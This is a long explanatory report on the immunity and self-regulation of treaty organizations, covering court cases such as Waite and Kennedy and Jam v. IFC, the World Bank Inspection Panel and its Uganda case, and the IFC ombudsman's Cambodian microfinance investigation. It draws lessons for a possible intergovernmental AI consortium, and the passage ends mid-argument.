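# Self-regulation by treaty organizations as a model for governing international AI labs

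## Why treaty organizations have to police themselves

A treaty organization, also called an intergovernmental organization, is a body that several states create by agreement, with its own legal personality, staff and governing board. Examples include the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. National courts can rarely hear cases against these organizations, which are therefore restrained mostly by checks they set up themselves, such as complaint panels, ombudsmen, inspectors and safety rules. How well these checks work now matters for AI policy too, because some researchers and policymakers want states to build advanced AI together in an organization of the same legal type.

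### Who runs them and why they are immune

Legal personality means that the organization acts in law under its own name. The UN, for instance, can sign contracts, own land and sue. Member states found the organization, pay for it and decide what its charter says. Their representatives sit on a governing board, which directs the organization and oversees management, the permanent staff leaders who do the daily work. Voting rules vary between boards. At CERN, each member state sends two delegates and has one vote, according to the London policy institute Chatham House. At the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, votes follow shareholdings. The United States held 20.99 percent of the votes in 2019, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Supreme Court Ruling in Jam v. IFC Increases Pressure*.

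Legal immunity stops national courts from hearing cases against a treaty organization. States grant it mainly because every organization has to be based in some country. Without immunity, that country's judges, police and tax office would have power over a body that belongs to all the members, and a government that lost a board vote could challenge the result in its own courts. Immunity also blocks claims by people the organization injures, although the reason for granting it has little to do with them.

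The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) contains a very wide version of the rule. Under Section 2, the UN is immune from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case, and even then no court may seize its assets. Sections 3 and 4 make its premises and archives inviolable, which rules out police searches and court orders for documents. Officials have immunity for what they say and do in their official capacity. The Secretary-General must lift an official's immunity if it would impede justice and lifting it would not harm the UN's interests, but the Secretary-General judges both points.

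In return for the UN's immunity, Section 29 requires it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character" to which it is a party, and for disputes involving officials whose immunity has not been waived. (Private law covers contracts, property and injuries between one party and another.) The duty is binding, but the drafters did not specify a tribunal or a deadline, and they gave injured people no way to enforce it. Section 30 sends disagreements about the Convention to the International Court of Justice, but its procedure for disputes with the UN itself is for member states. In July 1994, nearly half a century after the Convention was adopted, the General Assembly was still asking the Secretary-General which procedures existed. The United Nations' *Procedures in place for implementation of article VIII, section 29* came out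 of that request. The claims of cholera victims in Haiti later failed over the phrase "private law character".

Host states do not always honour immunity. The Yeshiva World's *UNRWA Account Targeted* reports that a Jerusalem court rejected an immunity claim by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and ordered a bank to pay about $3 million in city taxes from the agency's account. But in the two lines of cases that have shaped the subject, one European and one American, courts ultimately declined to hear the claims against the organization.

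### Waite and Kennedy: is there another remedy?

The European case law starts from the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British systems programmers who had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. They were never on the agency's payroll. A British firm and later a Dublin one supplied them, for some years through companies the two men had set up. When the Dublin firm let their contracts lapse at the end of 1990, they sued the agency in the local labour court, arguing that a German statute on temporary staff had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and labour courts at three levels accepted the claim. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case, and the agency's governing Council refused to waive immunity.

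The two men then brought a complaint against Germany for upholding the plea of immunity. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to have a civil claim heard by a tribunal. The Court reasoned that this right can be limited, but only if the limit serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim and leaves the core of the right intact. Immunity served a legitimate aim because it kept organizations "free from unilateral interference by individual governments". But states could not shed their human-rights duties by handing a field of work to an organization and making it immune. In weighing proportionality, the Court therefore considered it "a material factor" whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights.

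The European Court of Human Rights found that Waite and Kennedy had reasonable alternatives to suing the European Space Agency in German courts. The agency had an Appeals Board for staff disputes, which could itself rule on whether they counted as staff, and they could claim damages from the firms that had hired them out. All seventeen judges agreed that Germany had not violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

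The test gave the two men little help. They had not tried the Appeals Board, so nobody knew whether it would have accepted two contractors as staff, and the Court was satisfied that the Board had the power to decide that question. The Court also treated an alternative remedy as one factor to weigh, not a strict condition of immunity. The European Commission of Human Rights had examined the complaint first and found no violation by only seventeen votes to fifteen, so the question was closer than the Court's unanimous judgment suggests. Still, the ruling gives an organization with European members a reason to keep its own working tribunal, since a national court could cite the lack of one as grounds for refusing immunity.

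### Jam v. IFC: a power plant in Gujarat

The problem came up in American law over the Tata Mundra coal plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2008 the IFC lent Coastal Gujarat Power Limited $450 million for the plant. The loan agreement required the company to follow an environmental and social plan and allowed the IFC to withdraw its support if the company did not. The IFC's internal auditors later found that the company had not complied and criticized the IFC for inadequate supervision.

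In 2015 local farmers and fishermen, together with a village, sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They alleged that coal dust, ash and cooling water had destroyed or contaminated much of the surrounding air, land and water, and they relied on the audit for their claims of negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. They could not sue in India because the IFC has immunity there too, according to a case note in the American Journal of International Law, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019).

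In *Jam v. Int'l Fin. Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which gives organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments enjoy. In 1945 that immunity was almost total. In 1952 the State Department began to distinguish a government's sovereign acts from its commercial ones, and in 1976 Congress wrote the distinction into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which allows suits against foreign states over commercial activity that has a sufficient link to the United States. The justices held, by seven votes to one, that an organization's immunity changes with that of states and is not fixed at the 1945 level. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that Congress had wanted to attract organizations to the United States, and that since the core work of a body like the IFC is arguably commercial, the exception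 could hamper the work its members founded it to do.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law, Perkins and Pei (2019) described the ruling as a reversal of decades of precedent. The majority expected less disruption, noting that the Act sets only a default and that an organization's charter can specify a different level of immunity. The justices also thought that some development lending, such as conditional loans to governments, might not count as commercial.

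The district court dismissed the suit against the International Finance Corporation again in 2020, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). The commercial exception to immunity applies only if a suit is "based upon" commercial activity in the United States or an act performed there, which judges decide by identifying the suit's gravamen, or core. The panel relied on an earlier case in which a traveller bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured on the railway in Austria. The sale was harmless by itself, so the core of that suit lay in Austria. By the same logic, the loan from Washington was harmless until the plant did damage, so the core of this suit lay in India.

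The plaintiffs had argued that the court should look only at the IFC's own conduct, which took place in Washington, but the judges refused to limit the inquiry that way. They also held that the IFC had not waived its immunity, although the plaintiffs pointed to a treaty provision that "actions may be brought" against it. On 25 April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. After seven years, no court had ruled on whether the IFC was at fault.

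The gravamen test affects many suits besides the one over the power station, because many organizations take decisions at headquarters and carry them out elsewhere through borrowers, contractors or governments. The core of a suit against them will therefore often lie in a country where they are immune under some other law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC* lists a suit against the World Bank over a dam in China that failed for this reason, and another failed suit against the World Health Organization over its response to COVID-19. The UN never faced the risk of such suits succeeding, because the 1946 Convention protects it independently of the 1945 Act. Plaintiffs have had at least one success, described on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, in a ruling that the Pan American Health Organization's part in the alleged forced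 labour of Cuban doctors in Brazil counted as commercial activity.

### Self-regulation, accountability and capture

When courts are out of reach, only self-regulation remains. The organization writes the rules for its own conduct, and appoints and pays the people who check whether it follows them. Its main tool is the accountability mechanism, a unit inside a treaty organization that examines complaints against it and reports to the board, not to management. Many of these units are modeled on the World Bank's Inspection Panel. Reporting to the board gives the unit some distance from the managers whose work it examines. But the board also sets the unit's mandate and budget, and often approved the project that people are complaining about. Capture, in which an overseer serves those it oversees or those who control its mandate, budget and appointments, can therefore come from management or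 from the board.

Commentators disagree about whether the threat of a lawsuit improves self-regulation. The journal's note on *Jam v. International Finance Corp* argues that a small remaining risk of liability may push organizations to improve their internal mechanisms, and that without adequate recourse for injured people there is an "accountability gap". A commentary excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre accepts that possibility but warns that *Jam* could also discourage organizations from developing or keeping such mechanisms. The plaintiffs in the Tata Mundra suit, for instance, built their case on the IFC's own audit, and a general counsel who saw this might well prefer audits that found less. Neither side has much evidence yet, because so few suits have got past the question of immunity.

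Accountability covers three relationships, and a treaty organization can do well in one while failing in another. It answers to its member states, which vote on the board, approve budgets and can change the charter. It answers to its staff, who cannot take ordinary employment disputes to a national court and so need an internal tribunal. It may also answer to outsiders harmed by its work, who have no vote and no employment contract.

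The European Space Agency's rules, as the European Court of Human Rights described them in a judgment, give some people much better ways to bring a claim than others. Member states can take a dispute with the agency to an international arbitration tribunal. Staff can go to an independent Appeals Board, which can cancel the agency's decisions and order it to repair the damage. Outsiders with a written contract can go to arbitration, but those without one, such as a neighbour whose property is damaged by a test, need a member state to bring the claim to the tribunal for them. Lawyers who defend immunity by pointing to "internal remedies" usually mean the staff tribunals, which outsiders cannot use.

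### The same gap for an AI consortium

An AI consortium would be an organization that several states set up to build advanced AI systems themselves. CERN is the usual model, and Chatham House counts its privileges and immunities among the model's strengths, because they help to insulate it from political pressure in a way that even national laboratories cannot match. Chatham House also worries that large technology companies could capture a "CERN for AI", though it sees CERN's broad membership as some defence. If the founders copied the UN's terms, no national inspector could enter the consortium's data centres without permission, and no court could order it to hand over training records or safety test results. People harmed in one country by a system that the consortium had trained in another could meet the same obstacle as the villagers near Tata Mundra. The founders might also waive claims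 against one another, as the partners in the International Space Station did. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) draws on that precedent in its case for a world AI organization. A charter can instead grant a narrower immunity or name a court for outsiders' claims, but the founders would have the ordinary reasons to keep the consortium out of one another's courts, and probably a stronger one, since each would fear that the host state might use its judges or police to get hold of the models.

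## The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments, whereas the IFC lends to companies. In 1993 the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel, the first accountability body of its kind at an international financial institution. Its three members examine complaints that a project has harmed someone because Bank staff broke the Bank's own policies. The board acted under pressure, after campaigners, and then legislatures in donor countries, turned against the Bank over a dam in India.

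### The dam on the Narmada

According to Human Rights Watch, the Bank approved a $450 million loan in 1985 for the Sardar Sarovar dam, the first large dam in a scheme for the Narmada river in western India. The dam and its canals would force more than 120,000 people to move. Opponents organized the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), and Human Rights Watch reported that state authorities responded to the protests with arbitrary arrests and beatings.

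In June 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, appointed an outside team to review the project, a step that Himal Southasian's *Executive directors do not heed independent review* called unprecedented. Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, led the team, which reported in June 1992. According to the World Bank staff memo *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), he told the press that the builders had gone ahead without consulting the displaced people and without the data needed to judge either their needs or the environmental damage. He also criticized the Bank's "incremental strategy" of letting construction continue while asking the Indian authorities to improve resettlement bit by bit.

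Management's handling of the report did further damage. The directors depended on management for an account of its own mistakes, and the account they got was poor. In September 1992 management sent the board a document called *Next Steps*, which was supposed to show how the Bank would respond. Morse and his deputy protested to the new president, Lewis Preston, in a letter from the Sardar Sarovar Projects Independent Review (1992), that the document ignored or misrepresented their main findings. Management had told the directors that only about 24,000 would lose a significant share of their land to the canal. Morse replied that this figure counted families, which meant at least 120,000 people. Management had also assured the board that staff had discussed the review's doubts about river flow "at length" with the review's specialists. The discussions amounted to three telephone calls, and by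 the last of them the Bank's staff member still did not have the daily flow data.

Preston had meanwhile asked a vice president, Willi Wapenhans, to examine the Bank's operations as a whole. According to the Inspection Panel's anniversary history (2018), Wapenhans described an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for getting projects through the board and gave them little reason to care how the projects turned out.

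Donors had begun to use their money as leverage. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Finland and Canada cut their contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the arm of the Bank that lends to the poorest countries. The U.S. Congress threatened to withhold its 20 percent share. Representative Barney Frank's subcommittee heard testimony from people harmed by Bank projects and threatened to block the American contribution unless the Bank adopted reforms, including an accountability mechanism. The Narmada loan ended in 1993. *Muddy waters*, a study of the quarrel inside the Bank, describes it as the first loan the Bank had ever terminated over environmental or resettlement problems.

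### The bargain of 1993

By then, few people at the Bank still opposed some kind of mechanism, but there was disagreement about how independent it should be. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, had called for a permanent appeals body with access to all Bank documents, in a statement carried by Down To Earth's *Wanted*. In February 1993, four executive directors (the members of the Bank's board) proposed an in-house inspection unit, and staff argued that even this unit should meet only when needed. Daniel Bradlow, a law professor at American University, suggested an ombudsman who would review projects and make non-binding recommendations.

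At the board's first discussion in July, directors worried that a panel would interfere with their own role or management's, and that it would bring many expensive complaints. The general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, offered to control the risk through precise rules about who could complain and how. Most of the late changes to the draft served that purpose. After one director warned of frivolous requests from individuals, the drafters required at least two complainants. They also limited complaints to people in the borrowing country, so that foreign organizations could not file without the communities concerned. They removed the word "independent" from the Panel's title, although it remained in the first line of the resolution that the board passed on 22 September 1993.

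The board gave the Panel power to decide only whether the Bank had followed its own policies and whether any breach had caused harm. Campaigners immediately complained that this was too narrow, since a project could seriously harm people without breaking a policy. They also argued that a body inside the Bank's hierarchy could not be properly independent. Shihata, however, warned in a book the next year against letting high expectations expand the Panel's role beyond what the resolution allowed.

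### From complaint to action plan

The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) set out the current rules. At least two affected people in the borrowing country, or their local representative, can file a complaint after they or someone else has raised the problem with Bank management and given it a reasonable opportunity to respond. A foreign representative may act for them only in exceptional cases, with the board's agreement. A single executive director can also file a complaint over serious alleged violations. The board can order an investigation at any time, but the Panel cannot start one itself.

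A complaint can be a signed letter in any language. It must describe the harm, the project, what the Bank did or failed to do, and why management's answer was inadequate. Complainants need not name the policy they think the Bank broke. The Panel rejects anonymous complaints, but complainants can keep their identities secret from everyone outside the Panel and the Bank's mediation service. The Panel also rejects complaints about procurement. For projects the board approved from 8 September 2020 onwards, the deadline is 15 months after the loan closes. For older projects, the deadline is when the loan closes or when the Bank has paid out 95 percent of it.

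The Panel has 15 business days to decide whether to register the complaint. Management then has 21 business days to reply. It must either show that it has complied or intends to comply, or concede serious failures and say whether it, the borrower or some outside factor was responsible. In the 21 business days after that, the Panel usually visits the area and checks six eligibility criteria:

- at least two affected people with common concerns are in the borrower's territory;
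- they assert that a serious breach of Bank policy has harmed them or is likely to;
- they assert that management knew of the problem and failed to respond adequately;
- the matter does not concern procurement;
- the loan is still within the time limit;
- the Panel has not already made a recommendation on the matter, unless there is new evidence.

The second and third criteria depend on what the complainants assert, so complainants do not have to prove their case to be eligible. Eligibility does not guarantee an investigation, because the Panel also considers whether the project could plausibly have caused the harm, how serious the alleged breach is and whether management has already offered an adequate remedy. The Panel is not allowed to say at this stage whether the Bank broke its policies.

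The board automatically approves a Panel recommendation to investigate unless a director asks for a discussion within ten business days. The complainants and the borrowing government then have up to 30 business days to choose mediation by the Dispute Resolution Service, a separate unit. If they reach an agreement that covers all the issues, the Panel closes the case without ruling on whether the Bank complied.

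If an investigation goes ahead, the Panel publishes a plan within six weeks and aims to finish within six months of publishing it. Management must give the Panel access to its files and let it interview current and former staff. Construction continues during the investigation because the Panel cannot halt or delay a project, though it can warn the board of imminent harm. The Panel sends its report to the board and management first. Complainants receive a table of the findings and may read the full report at the Bank's country office on two consecutive working days, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement and cannot make copies.

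Management has six weeks to respond to the findings with an action plan. It must consult the people affected and get the borrower's agreement to any step that depends on the borrower. The Panel can tell the board whether the consultation was adequate. The board then decides whether to approve the plan, and the Bank publishes the Panel's report and management's within two weeks. If everyone keeps to the timetable and nobody opts for mediation, it takes a little over a year to get from a complaint to an approved plan.

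Management monitors its own progress on the plan. Since 2020 the board has also been able to order independent verification, which the Panel and the Bank's internal auditors share. The Panel scores a case on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm could recur and whether complainants risk retaliation. It recommends a site visit if six or more answers are yes, a review on paper if three to five are, and no verification if fewer are. The board must approve any verification too. The Panel first recommended verification in the 2025 fiscal year, for a coastal project in Togo, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

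### Members and limits

The Panel's three members must come from different countries. Under the Panel's founding resolution (World Bank, 1993), the Bank's president nominated them after consulting the directors, and the board appointed them, so the head of management helped choose the people who would investigate management. Members serve a single five-year term and can never work for the World Bank Group afterwards. Former staff and directors must wait two years before joining the Panel. These are sensible protections against capture, since members cannot seek reappointment or a later job at the Bank. According to the Inspection Panel, the chair works full time, and the other members do so only when the board agrees that the caseload justifies it.

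The first important limit on the Panel's power is that each investigation needs the board's approval. On paper, the board now has little discretion, because it must authorize any investigation the Panel recommends without judging the merits and can debate only the eligibility criteria. The board adopted this rule in a 1999 clarification, after years in which directors had argued over the substance of complaints before anyone had investigated them. Still, the government whose project is under complaint is represented on the board, and any director can force a discussion.

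The other limit concerns remedies. The Panel can recommend that the board open an investigation or verify a plan, but it may not recommend how to repair the harm it finds. It reports breaches and their consequences, and management proposes what to do about them. One argument for this division is that the Panel could hardly judge a remedy impartially if it had designed it. Another is that management has the staff and the relationship with the borrower. But the division also means that the people who broke the policy propose the remedy, and although the board receives the Panel's report too, it has only management's proposals to vote on.

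Gonzalo Castro de la Mata, who chaired the Panel until 2018, did not think it needed stronger enforcement powers. "Whenever we say something, the building shakes," he told Saldinger in *World Bank Inspection Panel chair* (2018). He conceded that redress was the weakest link, because a project may have closed or there may be no money left to pay for it, though he thought such cases rare. An investigation in Uganda during his term showed both that the Panel's findings could have a strong effect and that redress was difficult.

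### The road to Fort Portal

The Uganda Transport Sector Development Project began with a $190 million credit in 2009. In 2011 the Bank added $75 million to upgrade 66 kilometres of road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal in western Uganda. The Uganda National Roads Authority ran the project and hired a Chinese contractor, China Railways Seventh Group. Work began in August 2013 and brought about 400 workers into poor rural communities. Road workers harassed and sexually abused teenage girls, and pregnancies, HIV infections and school dropouts rose, according to *How a Community-Led Response to Sexual Exploitation in Uganda* (Berger, 2018), by the head of the Bank Information Center, a campaign group that monitors the Bank. A local charity, Joy for Children Uganda, uncovered the abuse in early 2014.

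Residents of the town of Bigodi wrote to the Panel that December and delivered the letter to the Bank's office in Kampala. Staff there opened it because it had no address for the Panel, then shared it with the roads authority. The Panel declined to register the complaint on the ground that management had not known of the problem. According to the Panel's page on the case, *Transport Sector Development Project*, it wanted to give management a chance to address the concerns.

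Management handled the allegations badly, according to the World Bank's unusually frank internal inquiry, *Lessons Learned and Agenda for Action* (2016). Two fact-finding missions in early 2015, made up largely of the people who supervised the project, found no evidence that project workers had abused children. Staff disagreed about whether to work with the charity Joy for Children, because it was also lobbying the Bank over its safeguard policies. The Bank confirmed two cases of child sexual abuse only in May 2015, on a joint visit with the charity. In August a mission reported that community leaders saw a marked improvement in the workers' behaviour.

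The villagers disagreed. In their second complaint, the *Request for an Inspection on the Impact of Kamwenge-Fort Portal Road Works* (2015), dated the same month, they protested that there had been no substantial progress. The Panel received it on 11 September with handwritten notes from 58 residents, and registered it.

Management suspended the project in October. In its *Management Response to Request for Inspection Panel Review* (World Bank, 2015), sent that December, it conceded policy breaches, insufficient supervision and credible evidence of at least three cases of sexual misconduct with minors. It also disclosed that a child had drowned in an excavation pit and that the roads authority had not reported the death. On 22 December the Bank cancelled what remained of the credits. In August 2016 its president, Jim Yong Kim, called it a "highly unusual step" to cancel before the Panel had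 finished its investigation (World Bank, 2016). The board did not approve that investigation until the end of January, after the cancellation.

The Panel reported in August 2016. According to the World Bank's summary that November (World Bank 2016), the Panel confirmed the villagers' claims, found a substantial number of breaches and concluded that management had been slow to recognize the problem and respond. The Panel examines only the Bank, so it did not judge the contractor or the roads authority.

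The internal inquiry explained how the breaches happened. Staff had put the road in too low a risk category, so it received less money and scrutiny. Supervision missions before April 2015 included one junior social specialist. The contractor's plan for managing social risks should have been ready before work started, but the Bank asked for it three times and did not see it until about two years into construction. The Bank had a contractual right to stop paying but seldom used it. It had also hurried to lend because $70 million had to be committed within the fiscal year. These failures resembled those Wapenhans had described.

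The board approved the action plan on 22 November 2016. The Bank had already begun to pay for help by then. Some of the results appear in the World Bank's *Second Progress Report on the Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (2018):

- 1,061 girls had received support through 35 clubs, which an organization called BRAC ran.
- A further grant of $673,000 paid for services for child survivors and for prevention work in the two districts.
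- 2,949 people, 98 percent of the claimants on this road, had received full compensation for land and property. On another road under the same project, 1,020 of 3,935 people were still waiting.
- Grievance committees along the roads had settled 116 of 259 complaints.

An audit that the Bank commissioned found that the compensation process had generally not followed the project's own guidelines. The case closed in June 2020. Accountability Console's *Transport Sector Development Project*, part of a database of such complaints, marks 26 of the 27 commitments as accomplished, all except cash compensation. Cancelling the credits did not stop the road, which the contractor had substantially finished by July 2017. By cancelling them, the Bank gave up its remaining loan money as a means of pressure and had to find other funds for much of the remedy.

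The changes to Bank policy reached further than the local remedies. The Bank wrote guidance on the risks of an influx of workers and tightened the social conditions in its construction contracts. In August 2017, a task force on gender-based violence recommended that contractors adopt codes of conduct forbidding sex with anyone under 18 and disclose any contract they had lost over sexual abuse. It also called for outside monitors on high-risk projects. Kim promised to carry out its recommendations in full.

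Berger considers this a success, but an unusual one. Management usually responds to complaints by arguing that it complied, and it had produced nothing comparable to the Uganda inquiry in any other recent case. She attributes the difference partly to the strength of the Panel's report and the commitment of senior people, including Kim, but also to international press coverage, persistent campaigning and frequent pressure from the U.S. government. However, the Bretton Woods Project's *How will the World Bank reform after its disastrous Uganda transport project* (2017) reported that civil society groups found the response lacking and doubted that the Bank would learn from it. Even on Berger's reading, the Panel needed considerable outside help to get this result.

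### Should the Panel be a last resort?

If the Panel had registered the first letter, the investigation might have begun nine months earlier. Whether it should have registered the letter depends on one's view of why complainants must approach management first.

The Panel reasoned in 2015 that management deserved a chance to act on concerns it had not heard before. This makes sense in ordinary cases, because management can move a drainage ditch or pay a late claim in weeks, while an investigation takes most of a year and leaves the remedy to management anyway. The Panel's procedures accordingly treat the Panel as one of several remedies, along with complaint offices inside projects and the borrowing country's own system. The rule also keeps the Panel's attention on how the Bank behaves once it knows of a problem. The Panel has sometimes postponed its recommendation even on an eligible complaint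 to give the two sides more time.

The Uganda case is a strong argument against requiring complainants to go to management first when the allegations are grave. Management's ignorance was part of the breach, because proper supervision would have revealed the abuse. Managers also had the most to lose if the allegations were confirmed, and Berger says that they initially refused to take responsibility and denied that sexual exploitation was happening around the project. The complainants also risked retaliation, since the roads authority now had their letter. The Bank set up a hotline for reports of retaliation and received none, but it could not have known that in advance.

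The current rules partly address this. Complainants can have somebody else inform management on their behalf, and they can ask the Panel to keep their names confidential. But the rules set no time limit on management's "reasonable opportunity" to respond. After management took nearly six months over the Bigodi complaint, the Bank's internal inquiry recommended that an independent team report to management within 30 days of a serious complaint. A similar time limit, after which the Panel would register the complaint whether or not management had responded, would preserve most of the rule's benefit and remove its worst effect.

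### Caseload and reforms

The flood of complaints that directors feared in 1993 has not come. By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, fewer than six a year, about projects in 56 countries, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, by Bradlow and David Hunter, another law professor who helped create the Panel. Of these, 52 came from Africa. In the 2025 fiscal year the Panel processed eight new complaints and registered six. The number may be low partly because of the filing rules and because few villagers have heard of the Panel. Many complaints also do not lead to an investigation, because the Panel does not register them, recommends against investigating or waits while the parties negotiate.

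The board has revised the Panel's rules several times. After the 1999 clarification, the next large review began in 2017. In November 2018 directors formally recognized the Panel's advisory work, in which it draws general lessons from past cases, and agreed to let complainants see investigation reports before the board meets. The September 2020 resolution introduced verification and the 15-month window after a loan closes. On the same day the board created the World Bank Accountability Mechanism, which put the Panel and the new Dispute Resolution Service under one Secretary.

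That arrangement lasted less than five years. After an outside review, the board abolished the Secretary's post in January 2025 and had the two units report to it separately. The Inspection Panel's *World Bank Board Approves Changes to the Structure of the Accountability Mechanism* (2025) announced the change under a headline about the Panel's operational independence. An executive secretary now handles administration for both units. The structure may soon change again, because in March 2026 the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), from a task force commissioned by the board, set out ways to merge both units with the IFC's complaints office.

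## The World Bank's private-sector watchdog and the board that overruled it

The Inspection Panel has no authority over the IFC, which lends to companies and buys shares in them. Complaints about IFC projects go to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), an office that also covers the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank Group's insurer against political risk. The CAO wrote the audit that the Tata Mundra villagers later relied on in their lawsuit. It has wider formal powers than the Panel in almost every respect. But in June 2026 the IFC's board rejected the main finding of a CAO investigation, and less than two weeks later the board ordered the CAO to stop work on similar complaints.

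### Wider powers than the Panel's

Like an ombudsman, the CAO settles complaints informally, but it can also investigate them. It first decides whether a complaint is eligible, using criteria that the Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms found simpler and less restrictive than the Panel's. It then asks the complainants and the company whether they want mediation, which it runs itself. If either side refuses, the case passes to the CAO's compliance staff. They conduct an appraisal, a preliminary review of whether the complaint merits an investigation, and investigate if it does. People who complain to the Panel can get mediation only after the Panel has recommended an investigation.

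The CAO can open an investigation without a board vote or even a complaint. If it finds a breach and related harm, it can recommend how to repair the harm, which the Panel may not do. It also monitors management's action plan, whereas the Panel needs the board's approval each time it wants to verify one. The CAO's mediation seems to work for both sides. In its surveys on 23 cases between 2017 and 2024, companies and community members gave similar scores for process and outcome, roughly seven to eight out of ten. Campaign groups that brought complaints gave somewhat lower scores, and participants were least happy with how long compliance cases took.

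Two of the CAO's limits mattered a great deal later. It may judge only whether the IFC followed its own environmental and social policies. It may not say whether those policies are adequate, and it makes no finding on whether the company met the IFC's standards. The board also has some control over the process. Management can ask directors to review a decision to investigate, and directors vote on management's response to the finished report.

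### Bridge schools and Liberian rubber

In September 2020 the CAO opened an investigation on its own initiative into the IFC's investment in Bridge International Academies, a company that runs private schools in Africa. The concerns included allegations of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the news site The Intercept alleged that IFC management had interfered with the investigation, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*. The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer investigated the allegation and found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" the CAO, but said the IFC could have cooperated in a "more timely, efficient, and rigorous manner".

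That conclusion about motive cleared management of the worst charge, but an investigator who depends on management for files and interviews loses the same months whether the delay is deliberate or careless. The IFC did not produce its action plan for Bridge until 2024, more than three years after the CAO opened the case. By then the IFC faced another problem, which the task force found in several of the hardest CAO cases. Once the IFC has sold its stake, it has little leverage over the company, and the two sides disagree about whether the IFC must pay for repairs itself.

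In Liberia, the board was the obstacle. ICIJ reported in 2025 that directors had spent more than a year blocking publication of a highly critical CAO report on abuses at a rubber company that the IFC had backed. Management had not stopped the investigation, but an unpublished report puts no pressure on anyone, and the people who suffered the abuse cannot use it to seek a remedy. The CAO's freedom to investigate without a vote does much less good if directors can withhold the results.

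### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

Microfinance, the business of making small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away, grew fast in Cambodia. Between 2005 and 2024, the number of microfinance institutions rose from 16 to 89 and the number of borrowers from about 378,000 to 1.47 million, according to IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026). Lenders began by making loans without collateral to groups whose members guaranteed one another's debts, then moved to individual loans, usually secured by a land title. By 2024 the average loan was more than $5,100, over four times the median annual income per head. The IFC invested more than $400 million in Cambodian lenders over ten years and kept investing after warnings about debt and predatory lending that went back to 2016, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

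In February 2022 two Cambodian groups, the human rights league LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the CAO on behalf of 19 borrowers, one of whom later dropped out of contact. Seven of the other 18 were Indigenous. The borrowers had loans from one or more of six lenders that the IFC financed directly or through investment funds. They said credit officers came to their homes every month or every two weeks, went to the village chief about the debt and in some cases threatened to call the police. Most had sold land because they felt pressured to repay, and had lost all or part of their livelihood as a result, though no lender had seized anyone's land. Some had cut back on food.

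The CAO found the complaint eligible in April 2022. The parties could not agree on mediation, so in November the case went to the compliance staff. IFC management responded that lending and debt collection lay outside the Sustainability Framework, the environmental and social rules the CAO uses to assess the IFC. Management offered to help the borrowers take their cases to the lenders, but the borrowers' representatives did not accept the offer.

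On 13 June 2023, after a seven-month appraisal, the CAO concluded that the complaint merited an investigation. Management asked the board to review the decision, which LICADHO's *Cambodia* (2023) called an "unprecedented move". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) reported that the directors gave themselves until 28 July to uphold or overturn it. On 21 July management argued its case before a board committee. Management later withdrew its objections, according to ICIJ, and the investigation went ahead. The withdrawal apparently did not settle whether the framework protected borrowers. The CAO investigated for two more years on the basis that it did, while management still held that it did not. During that time, the CAO accepted nine more complaints from Cambodian borrowers.

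The CAO sent its report to the board on 14 October 2025. The final version ran to 142 pages, though an earlier draft seen by ICIJ described the problems in far more detail. The CAO found that the IFC had broken its Sustainability Policy by not meeting its obligations to protect poor and vulnerable people, ensure that lenders had adequate complaint channels, and prevent harm to Indigenous peoples and their land. Lenders had taken plots inside Indigenous territories as collateral, and the IFC had relied on their assurances that there was no such risk, without documented verification. The CAO made seven recommendations, five about Cambodia and two about the IFC's general practice.

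### Does the policy protect borrowers?

Management replied on 5 February 2026 that it would present no action plan because there was no breach to correct. It called the harm serious but objected to the rule the CAO had applied.

Management argued that the Sustainability Policy concerns the effects of a business on the "surrounding community and workers". When the IFC invests through a bank, that business is whatever the final borrower does with the money. If a farmer borrows to grow cassava, the IFC has to consider how the cassava field affects the neighbours, the workers and the land. On this reading, the policy does not cover the farmer's contract with the bank, because the farmer is the bank's customer, and neither the policy nor the IFC's standards for its clients list customers among the people to protect. The IFC deals with risks to customers through the Client Protection Principles,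 an industry code on over-indebtedness, pricing and debt collection, and writes matching promises into its agreements with lenders.

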